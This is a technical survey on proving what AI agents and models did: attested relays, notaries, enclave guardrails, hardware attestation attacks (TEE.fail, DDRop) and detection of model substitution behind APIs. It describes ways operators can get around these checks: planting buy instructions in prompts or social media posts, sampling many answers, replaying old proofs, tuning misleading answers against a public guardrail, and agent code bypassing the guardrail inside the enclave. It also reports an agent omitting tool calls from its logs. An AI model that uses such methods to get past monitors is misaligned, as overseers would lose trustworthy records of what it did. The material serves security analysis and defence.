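Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to show that the two methods can work together. It collects prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket through an enclave relay, and uses the odds as a measure of market sentiment. It then queries Claude Haiku 4.5 through a notary for a decision and places any trade on CoW Swap, a blockchain exchange. The agent submits its proofs with each decision, and anyone can check them on a web page. An earlier workshop paper by Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, *Proofs of Autonomy*, also tested a crypto-trading agent and reported less than two seconds of overhead per interaction after set-up.

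Prices and odds are public, so it doesn't matter if the relay's host reads them, but a request to Claude contains an API key and perhaps a proprietary prompt. The researchers tried both methods for this request, with 20 runs each. A decision took 4.20 seconds on average through the relay and 5.80 through the notary. They chose the notary for its secrecy, judging that an agent that trades only periodically could tolerate the extra 1.6 seconds.

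That reasoning applies if someone else hosts the relay. An operator who hosts it already knows the API key and the prompt, so there is nothing to hide from the host. Using the relay for everything would then be faster. By the composition theorem, it would also leave the enclave as the only target, whereas VeriTrade's evidence, as built, fails if either the enclave or the notary fails. But the operator would have physical access to that enclave.

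VeriTrade shows that the parts work together at a tolerable speed. Grigor and colleagues don't report any attempt by outsiders to cheat it, which would test the design better.

### Dictating the answer

An operator can dictate the model's answer through the prompt, and the answer will still be authentic. For example, an operator who owns a little-known token could add a line to the prompt telling the model to answer "BUY" whatever the data shows, then hide the prompt and reveal only the answer with a valid proof.

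The natural defence is VET's request function, which lets the relying party rebuild the request from the proven prices and see that the extra line doesn't belong. But the relying party then needs access to the whole request apart from the API key, and Grigor and colleagues also want operators to be able to keep their prompts secret.

As a compromise, the operator can publish a hash of the secret prompt in advance and prove each time, in zero knowledge, that the hidden text matches it. This stops the operator from changing the prompt for a particular trade, and TLSNotary's software can already prove hashes of hidden text. But a standing instruction to favour the token would produce the same hash every time, so someone independent still has to read the prompt.

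An operator can also manipulate an agent whose prompt is fully public by putting instructions in the data inserted into that prompt. If the agent reads social media posts, the operator can write one that tells it to buy. The tool's proof will correctly show that the post came from the site. Grigor and colleagues exclude collusion between operators and outside services from their threat model, but that exclusion doesn't cover this attack, because the operator needs only an ordinary user account.

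### Picking one answer from many

An operator who can't change the prompt can still repeat a request and publish only the most convenient answer. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the desired answer, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 69 attempts, it is about 50%. At VeriTrade's 5.80 seconds per decision, 300 attempts in a row would take 29 minutes.

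A reader who has the full request can send it to the same model many times and count how often the published answer comes up. If it appears twice in 200 tries, the operator either sampled repeatedly or got lucky. A long series of such rare answers would be hard to explain by luck. This check costs money, and it works only while the provider still offers the same model.

It would be better to know how many times the operator asked, but the operator's own log can't establish that. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general version of this. In the case of sampling, an operator who asked once and an operator who asked 300 times but logged only one attempt can produce identical signed logs, so no method that reads only the log can correctly certify that it is complete. Hash chains and outside checkpoints cover only the entries the operator submitted, so checking completeness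 requires a second record kept by someone else.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both kinds of record on coding agents. They made one agent's software omit a model's reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The software's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also kept a separate log of the traffic between the software and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs, though nobody had planted those omissions.

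A relay or notary is well placed to keep such a second record by numbering each agent's sessions. If an operator published decision 1 and then decision 301, readers could ask about the 299 in between. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, numbers its entries for the same purpose.

Dai and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox they controlled, but a real operator can also contact the provider directly, and nobody numbers those requests. The operator could test the agent's prompt with each new set of prices, wait until the model tends to answer "buy", and only then open a numbered session.

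An identity document could remove much of this freedom by specifying when the agent decides. For example, if the agent must make one numbered decision at noon each day, its operator can't choose the moment. The operator could still suppress an unwelcome decision and blame a technical fault, though followers would notice if this happened often.

Other services can supply records too. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes treating every service an agent contacts as a witness to what the agent did. In VeriTrade's case, the exchange already records trades publicly, so an observer could look for trades that lack a matching proof. This would expose an operator who bypassed the model, but not one who sampled it repeatedly, because the discarded answers never reach the exchange.

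### Reusing an old proof

If Claude answered "hold" on Monday, the operator could resubmit the proof of that answer on Thursday, when a new request might have produced "sell". *AEX* lists stale attestations as an attack, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent them.

The parts of a proof can also differ in age. The operator could save the relay's evidence of Monday's price and give that price to Claude on Thursday. Both parts would be genuine, and the price in the request would match the price in the relay's statement.

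A smart contract can reject a proof it has already accepted, but it can't detect an old proof that the operator has never used. A nonce in the request would reveal that the proof is old, but only to the relying party who chose the nonce. For an agent with many followers, Grigor and colleagues suggest using a randomness beacon such as drand, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. A request containing the number published at noon on Thursday can't have been made before then. They also suggest cryptographic timestamps, which could show that a proof existed by a certain time.

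The request function would need a place for the beacon's number, and the relay would have to include the number in its statement about the price. Even then, the operator could sample repeatedly between the number's publication and the decision deadline. An hour allows about 620 attempts at 5.80 seconds each, so the notary would have to limit each agent to one session per number.

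## Running the agent itself in an enclave: the Proof-of-Guardrail system

VET left the agent's own program on the operator's server and required a proof for the output of each service it used. The operator could instead run that program in an enclave. It assembles the model's prompt, carries out tool calls and applies any safety filter, so attesting it can support claims that a relay's receipt can't, such as "this answer went through a safety check before you saw it".

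Users currently cannot check such a claim. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives the fictional example of ALICE Finance Copilot, an investment bot that advertises fact-checked answers. Its developer has switched off the fact-checker and told the model to encourage people to buy ALICE stock. Publishing the whole program would expose this, but honest developers also want to keep their prompts secret.

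*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest an agent's safety filter, or guardrail, while keeping the rest of the agent private. The guardrail checks a model's inputs, tool calls or answers, either against fixed rules or with a second model that predicts whether they are safe.

### From question to attested answer

The developer divides the program into a public wrapper, which contains the guardrail and its settings, and a private agent. In the prototype, the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use tools and answer messages on its developer's behalf. It used GPT-5.1 as its model and ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave. An answer is produced as follows:

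1. The enclave loads the wrapper, and AWS's hypervisor records its measurement.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent as a secret input. The agent arrives after the measurement, so it has no effect on it.
3. A user sends a question, x. The agent can reach a model only through a small server in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes and calls GPT-5.1 over the internet.
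4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), where r is the answer, and requests an attestation document that contains d.
5. The user validates the document against the published wrapper and recomputes d.

The wrapper gets a new attestation document for every answer, so the document's timestamp applies to that answer. OpenGradient's gateway instead gets its document at start-up.

The document contains only the hash d and the usual Nitro fields, and nothing about the private agent. But the system doesn't hide the conversation from the developer, who may be running the bot on a personal social media account and can read the messages there anyway.

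Jin and colleagues also connected the agent to the messaging app Telegram. In their sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. The bot advises against it and adds a summary containing the line "tee_verified: true". The model writes that summary, so a bot with no enclave could write the same line. The evidence is the attestation document, which the wrapper adds to the chat when the user types a command.

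The Telegram version leaves the question out of the hash. The user knows what they asked, but someone who sees the conversation later can't verify the question.

### What the tests covered

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. Any working attestation system should catch such changes, and the results provide little evidence about whether the guardrail would stop a developer who leaves the wrapper alone and tries to get a harmful answer past it.

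The Proof-of-Guardrail paper reports delays measured with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, checked examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with AI. Loki, a fact-checker that extracts claims and searches the web for evidence, checked answers to factual questions.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
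| Writing the answer, ToxicChat | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer, factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, so a user of the Llama Guard version would wait about a second longer in total. The times varied widely between examples, so the percentages are rough. The prototype also turns off streaming so that the guardrail can check complete answers.

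The extra cost is more significant. The enclave has to hold the entire guardrail program, its dependencies and a Linux kernel in memory, so it needs a larger machine. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small server that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. This is about $140 a month instead of $8, before any charges for the models.

### A harmful answer with a valid attestation

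A guardrail can run exactly as published and still misclassify answers. In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples. At that rate, 46% of unsafe answers would reach users with a valid attestation. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples but also rejected 39% of the factual ones.

A dishonest developer can deliberately search for misleading answers that the guardrail misses. The guardrail has to be public so that users can verify it, which means ALICE's developer can download a copy and test answers on it in private. Once a wording passes reliably, the developer adds it to the agent's secret prompt.

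Suppose a user then asks whether to buy ALICE stock. The bot falsely claims that independent auditors have just confirmed a doubling of ALICE's revenue, and politely suggests speaking to a financial adviser. The user loses money, yet the attestation passes every check because the published guardrail did examine the answer and let it through. If the guardrail only checks for toxic content, the developer may not even need to search for wording that gets past it.

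In Sahara AI's demonstration, the wrapper also adds a public instruction telling the model to give balanced information. The attestation proves that the wrapper added this instruction, but not that the model followed it. The model might not, especially if the secret prompt conflicts with the instruction.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and attacked, since few people can judge a guardrail from its code. This would help users avoid weak guardrails, but a determined developer could still look for gaps in a good one.

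The prototype's attestation also doesn't cover Llama Guard, which ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter to get a safety verdict. The attestation covers the code that made this call, but the relying party has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model.

### The private agent as a way in

The private agent runs in the same enclave as the wrapper, and nobody outside can inspect the agent. If it can run commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. In the prototype, a small attestation server inside the enclave accepts data and returns a signed document containing that data. An agent with direct access to this server could presumably submit an answer that the guardrail had never seen.

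*ClawGuard*, Jin's introduction to the software, calls it a research prototype and states that its guarantee assumes no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave. That is a significant assumption for OpenClaw, whose main attraction is that it can carry out actions. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that the enclave can't execute. A developer with custom tools would then have to publish them as part of the wrapper.

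Experience with a larger system suggests that this danger is real. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security review of the enclaves that WhatsApp uses for AI features such as message summaries, listed 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. Before launch, Meta fixed the flaws that compromised users' privacy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concluded that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. This conclusion applies to Proof-of-Guardrail, where the entire agent is an unmeasured input.

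### An agent that held its own X account

An enclave can also help show that nobody is secretly writing an agent's posts. Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, after some of its agents appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. He classed 15.3% of active agents as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans, based on how regularly they posted. But posting times are only indirect evidence, because a person can write posts and schedule them at regular intervals.

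A team from the AI developer Nous Research and Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum, had already tried to shut the operator out of an agent, TEE_HEE. The agent ran in an Intel TDX enclave and, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, began posting on X on October 29, 2024.

A human had to open the account and would know its password. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the agent's program took over. The creators gave it the login details for an email account and an X account. The program used a browser inside the enclave to confirm that the email account had no recovery options and to change its password to one it had just generated. It changed the X password the same way, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out all other sessions. It then obtained an access token that let it post every 30 minutes.

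Immediately after changing the password, the program requested a hardware attestation containing the account's name. Anyone who had read the source code could conclude from the attestation that the program had taken over the account. X didn't have to change anything or take part.

But the creators kept some control. After seven days, the program would print the login details to a log so that they could recover the account, and they could switch off the machine at any time. They also relied on OpenRouter to run the model, so the attestation didn't establish which model had written a post, or even that a model had written it.

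Others had power over the account too. X could suspend it, and the email company controlled the address needed to recover it. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, which describes a related Flashbots experiment, notes that the owner of the X developer account could cut off the program's access by revoking its keys.

Outsiders also couldn't check everything the enclave had loaded. The measurement covered a configuration file that contained API keys, so the creators couldn't publish it. Phala, which supplied the enclave framework, used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the file named the published program, without revealing the rest of the file. But the proof covered only the program's name and hash, and a hidden setting can change how a program behaves. The base system image also wasn't fully reproducible yet.

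TEE_HEE therefore demonstrated less than its creators' description of it as "truly autonomous" suggests. If the hardware and the hidden settings were sound, its creators couldn't post from the account for a week. But they had written the program that controlled what to ask the model and when to post, and they had physical access to the machine, which matters for attacks on the hardware.

### Fetching a document and judging it

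TEE_HEE and Proof-of-Guardrail both depend on models outside the enclave. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) puts the model inside it, so one attestation covers both fetching a document and judging it. For example, a user might want to prove a steady income to a landlord without handing over bank statements. The enclave logs in to the user's bank and email accounts, downloads the relevant records over TLS, and gives them to an open model with a published prompt. The landlord receives the model's conclusion, the prompt and the names of the sources, all signed by the enclave.

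The prototype ran on Google's cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the main processor and an Nvidia H100 running the model in a protected mode. Google signed the attestation, so a relying party had to trust Google instead of checking Intel's evidence directly. The relying party also had to trust Google's build service to link the running program to the published source.

As with guardrails, a faithful run can produce a misleading result. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a credential that rates a person's expertise in electronics out of ten, based on their Amazon purchases. They measured a small model's error against the nearest of three leading models' ratings. Without manipulation, the average error was 0.45 points. It rose to 1.24 points when they added up to $20 of purchases chosen to confuse the model, and to 1.75 with $100, even though the purchase records and the attestation would all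 be genuine.

The same method could address the problem of the private agent. Allen and colleagues point out that attestation alone can't show that secret code has a particular property. With πCreds, a model in an enclave reads the secret code and issues a signed audit containing the code's hash. A user accepts the audit only if the running service's attestation contains the same hash. Proof-of-Guardrail would need to add a hash of the private agent to its attestation documents, because its measurement covers only the wrapper.

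In a demonstration, the auditing model found an exposed API key and a database vulnerability in a deliberately flawed web server. A dishonest developer could write code or comments to mislead the model. Breckenridge and colleagues have not yet tested how well an audit would withstand this.

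## Forged hardware evidence: the TEE.fail attack

An enclave's attestation proves little if someone outside the hardware can use the key that signed it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC announced that they had extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) puts the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had suggested about $170,000.

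The attack's main component is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the recording contains only ciphertext. But some of that ciphertext repeats, and the repeats were enough to recover the key.

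### What repeated ciphertext gives away

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps a "yes" or "no" in one block of memory and updates it every minute. An observer who records the ciphertexts A, B, A, A can't decrypt them, but can tell that the first, third and fourth values were equal. If the observer knows that the first was "yes", they can infer that the third and fourth were also "yes" and the second was "no".

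A program that signs messages can leak its key in much the same way. ECDSA, the signature method Intel's attestation uses, requires a new secret number k for each signature. The program processes k a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a precomputed table for each group of bits. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k requires 64 fetches. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and compared each fetch with it. Every match gave them a few more bits of k.

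Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from a single signature:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two numbers that make up the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant.

Intel's first enclaves, in desktop processors, didn't have this weakness. They protected so little memory that Intel could use probabilistic encryption, which turns the same data into different ciphertext each time, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025). Server enclaves often protect terabytes, and probabilistic encryption at that size would slow the machine down badly.

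### Vouching for a program that never ran

The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted from the Intel server normally certifies a second key, which a program written by Intel uses to sign attestations. A thief can use the stolen key to certify their own second key, then sign an attestation with it containing any measurement they like. A relying party will find an unbroken chain of signatures leading back to Intel.

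The server had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that an attestation the researchers forged with nonsensical measurements still passed with this status. According to the essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

An attacker who can forge attestations can forge a model's answer with little more work. The attacker generates a key pair and puts the public key in a false attestation, along with the measurement of an honest, published relay. The attacker can then use the private key to sign any question paired with any invented answer. A reader who rebuilds the relay from its source code will get the same measurement, so this check does not detect the forgery.

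On AMD's newest servers, the researchers stole a different kind of key. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. This would be just as damaging for a relay, because its operator could run the honest program, obtain a genuine attestation for its public key, and then steal the private key from memory. The operator could then sign false receipts that the genuine attestation would cover, without forging any hardware evidence.

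Nvidia's protected GPUs can produce attestations, but these aren't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Together with a forged Intel attestation, this let them run a chat program for language models without any protection and still pass Nvidia's checks. Users would have believed that the hardware was hiding their conversations from the operator.

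### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack on servers with older DDR4 memory that several of the same researchers had published a month earlier. Both attacks only monitor memory traffic. Battering RAM, developed by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead redirects the processor's reads and writes to other parts of memory.

That trick doesn't work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents one that does. It uses an interposer to make the memory module silently discard a write, so the old data stays in place. The processor can still decrypt the old data and cannot detect that it is out of date.

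| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Memory slot and operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key in under 45 minutes; joined a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, control of the software | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
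| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Memory slot and operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine; reused an Nvidia attestation |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the software | $159 | Forged a TDX measurement; read another virtual machine's memory |

DDRop may be the most convenient of these attacks for a dishonest relay operator. The operator could start a modified relay in a TDX virtual machine, then replace the measurement that the hardware recorded at launch with the honest relay's measurement. Intel's software would then sign a valid attestation containing the false measurement, so the operator would not need to steal a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the interposer's schematics and firmware.

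### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, not failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave it as the reason for planning no mitigations. In a notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it told relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

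Chuang and colleagues accept that the makers designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security. They object that many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone's machine join if it presents a valid attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of enclaves, is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers.

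Intel stated the limit in advance, so its point about its specification is fair, but few users seem to have noticed the limit. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose public descriptions of their enclaves' protection were confusing, misleading or false.

The exclusion matters a great deal for attesting a model's output because the relay's owner often has a reason to forge evidence. The owner might be a researcher with a relay in the office or a company that hosts its own trading agent. Either could use the attack equipment without having to hide it or get past a guard.

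The cost doesn't grow with the number of forgeries either. If the equipment costs $1,000 and the owner signs 10,000 false receipts, each one costs ten cents. The forger also chooses the timestamps and sequence numbers, so the receipts can form a series with no gaps. A nonce from the relying party would show that a receipt was recent, but the forger could still invent the answer in it.

A receipt from a machine that its owner physically controls still has a little value, since most people who want to fake a chat can't build an interposer or write the software to use it. It might be good enough for an argument on social media, but it shouldn't decide whether a smart contract pays out a million dollars.

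### When Amazon holds the machine

TEE.fail doesn't give the operators of OpenGradient's gateway, AEGIS or Proof-of-Guardrail a way to forge receipts. All three systems run in AWS Nitro Enclaves, so their operators rent machines in Amazon's data centres and can't fit an interposer. A key stolen from an Intel server elsewhere won't help them either, because only Amazon can sign a Nitro attestation.

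Nitro's physical protection comes from Amazon's guards, locked doors and control of its staff. According to the Ritual developer's essay, Nitro lacks the memory encryption of Intel and AMD enclaves and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Trusting Amazon is reasonable for most disputes about a model's output. It has little to gain from helping a customer fake a transcript, and a lot to lose if an employee reveals that it did. Trusting it is harder to justify when it has a stake in the dispute. For instance, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so someone suing Anthropic over one of Claude's answers might prefer evidence that doesn't depend on Amazon. A government might also try to force a cloud company to attack its own enclaves, although Goodin notes that it isn't clear whether it could.

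A relying party also needs evidence that a cloud company holds the machine. A Nitro attestation provides this automatically, and Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature to Intel and AMD evidence. Google's ordinary TDX machines had no equivalent when the Ritual developer wrote the essay. The developer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked exactly like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Its separate Confidential Space service issues attestations signed by Google.

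### Proving where a machine is

Intel addresses this problem with the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each machine has an identifier, which the hardware includes in every attestation. A data centre signs a statement that it owns the machine with that identifier, and the relying party checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the statement. Someone who has stolen a key from a server at home can still forge attestations, but no reputable data centre will have endorsed that server.

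A matching endorsement doesn't prove the machine is still in the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre could remove an endorsed machine and keep using it elsewhere until the endorsement expired. Intel's scheme also doesn't cover the hypervisor. Its software tools were not yet available when the Ritual developer wrote about it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

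*Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which links the enclave's attestation to evidence from a TPM. A TPM is a separate security chip that records which software a server has started, and the data centre certifies its key. The scheme can check the hypervisor as well as the machine's owner, but it is harder to integrate. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular machines. This needs no new technology, but someone has to check every processor.

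Relying parties can also keep a list of the individual processors they accept. Secret Network, a blockchain affected by both WireTap and TEE.fail, now admits only known machines or ones with an endorsement from Azure. Such a list would suit a court or newspaper that deals with a few known relays, but it wouldn't help a stranger who comes across a receipt from an unfamiliar relay.

The machine's location matters for live connections too. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research into attested TLS, which ties a connection to an enclave's attestation. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, tested seven ways of making that link. With all seven, an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing, because the protocol checks which software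 is running but not which machine it is running on.

### Revocation, second makers and better memory

Revocation works only after somebody has discovered the theft. Intel can revoke its certificate for a stolen key, but a forger who stole the key from their own machine has no reason to report it, and the forged receipts look the same as genuine ones. If the theft is discovered, genuine receipts from that machine become doubtful too, unless an independent timestamp shows that they existed before the attack. An honest owner can reset the machine to give it a new identity, but its memory still has the same weakness. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

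Requiring hardware from two makers is less safe than it sounds. If an Intel relay passes a question to an AMD relay, which then contacts the provider, only the AMD relay sees the provider's connection. An operator who breaks into the AMD relay can invent an answer, and a correctly working Intel relay will sign it. If the two relays contact the provider separately, the model may answer each one differently, which is also the problem with using several notaries.

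A better arrangement would be to split a single connection between the two machines, as a user and a notary do in TLSNotary's joint mode, and require a signature from each. A forger would then have to break both machines. But if one person owns both, they may need little more than a second interposer, because TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD. The arrangement helps much more if the machines have different owners.

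Recent Intel processors offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode also blocks parts of DDRop, including the theft of another virtual machine's data. But even with the mode on, an operator can still use DDRop to forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, which is what a dishonest relay operator would need to do.

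Programmers could protect the most sensitive data themselves. Chuang and colleagues suggest combining every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption, so that the same data no longer produces the same ciphertext. This doubles the memory the data needs. It also wouldn't stop DDRop, because an old block would still decrypt correctly with its old counter.

A full repair would need encryption that produces different output each time the same data is written, and a processor that can detect outdated memory contents. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that adding such protection would significantly raise the cost of running a server. As of December 2026, owners of existing Intel and AMD servers can still carry out these attacks, and DDRop has made them cheaper.

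### Attacks that need no visit

Physical security doesn't stop software attacks. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs only a malicious hypervisor. The attack reroutes the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The security processor then proceeds as if it had set up the memory protections when it hasn't, and the attacker can read protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, which recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

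These attacks expose a gap in location proofs. A relay operator can rent a whole physical server from a reputable data centre and install their own hypervisor. The data centre would truthfully endorse the machine, but the operator could still attack it through software. Data Center Execution Assurance suits this case better because it also checks the hypervisor.

Chip makers can usually patch software flaws, and a relying party can then reject attestations from machines with old firmware. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the permanent seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. No later update can make that seed secret again, so relying parties may have to stop accepting Milan machines unless they trust everyone who has controlled them.

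## Which model answered: substitution behind an API and open models in enclaves

A relay or notary provides no evidence about which model answered, because it handles only the traffic entering and leaving the provider's server. This is true even if the relay runs on sound hardware and copies every byte.

Responses usually include a model name, which a receipt can cover, but the provider's server fills it in. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a returned name as the service's own statement. One reseller tested in the study returned a dated version name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and the undated name in the rest. A receipt would have preserved either name without showing whether it was correct.

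A provider may keep the same model name in its API after switching to a smaller model, compressing the original or installing an update. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may do this for profit or just to move traffic off an overloaded model. Without evidence from inside the server, an auditor can judge which model is running only by its answers.

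### Why compression is hard to detect

Cai and colleagues worked with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so they could run genuine copies for comparison. They focused on quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as eight in the FP8 and INT8 formats.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trained it on 10,000 answers from each version and checked it on 1,000 | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing |
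| Asking the model what it is | Put 500 identity questions to each version | Answers gave the family and developer, but not reliably the size or compression |
| Comparing samples of text | Used 25 prompts and ran 100 simulated audits per comparison | Weak on smaller models; at chance on larger ones with 20% of answers swapped |
| Benchmark scores | Ran four standard tests on original and compressed models | Scores were usually close |
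| Matching text exactly | Sent 100 questions to several services, with random sampling turned off | No service matched the local copy exactly |
| Log probabilities | Compared the probabilities a model gave its tokens on different chips and software | The most sensitive test, but honest set-ups differed too |

The classifier's failure was specific to compression. In earlier research, the same method was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger and smaller models from one series apart.

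Benchmarks failed partly because compression often reduces performance only slightly. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed FP8 version scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the FP8 version scored higher than the original. A customer who only wants good answers may lose little from such a swap, but a researcher who publishes results under the model's name has more reason to object. Compression can also lower smaller models' scores more. Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

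A dishonest provider can also interfere with the tests. It can recognise published benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can undermine questions about the model's identity with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made models from other developers much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

Log probabilities are harder to imitate, but an auditor needs the model's weights to know what they should be. The provider also has to return the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, and Anthropic returned none.

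### Swapping a fraction of the requests

A provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper model only some of the time. Suppose it sells model A but answers a random fraction q of requests with model B. An auditor has 125 test questions, of which A answers 98% correctly and B answers 60%. The expected share of wrong answers is then

0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.02 + 0.38q.

An honest provider would get 2.5 questions wrong on average. If the auditor raises the alarm at six or more wrong answers, an honest provider has about a 4% chance of setting it off. A dishonest one has these chances:

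| Requests swapped (q) | Expected wrong answers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 25% | 14.4 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 74% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 36% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 8% |

At 1%, the alarm is only about twice as likely to go off as it is with an honest provider. Cheating is also harder to detect when the substitute model is better. If B answered 90% of the questions correctly, the auditor would have only a 38% chance of catching a provider that sent a quarter of its requests to B.

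Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with real answers. They asked 25 questions five times each, then mixed answers from genuine and cheaper models in 1,000 simulated audits per setting. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a tenth of the answers sold as Claude Opus 5, their test detected the substitution in 94% of audits. When GPT-6 Luna wrote a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra, the test detected it in only 4% of audits, and when Luna wrote half, in 78%. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

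An auditor can make up for a small q by sending more requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out how many. In the easier case, the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives, and one such answer is enough. If a swapped answer gives itself away with probability t, and the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing the swap, the number of requests needed is

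m = ln(1/δ) / (q × t).

With t = 50% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 60 requests when q is 10% and 600 when q is 1%. If the two models' answers overlap too much for this method, the auditor has to detect a small shift in the average. The number of requests then grows with 1/q², so if q is ten times smaller, the auditor needs a hundred times as many requests.

Both formulas assume that the provider swaps models on randomly chosen requests. A provider that used the cheaper model only for long documents, or only at busy times, could pass a test of short questions sent at night.

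### The black-box tests of 2026

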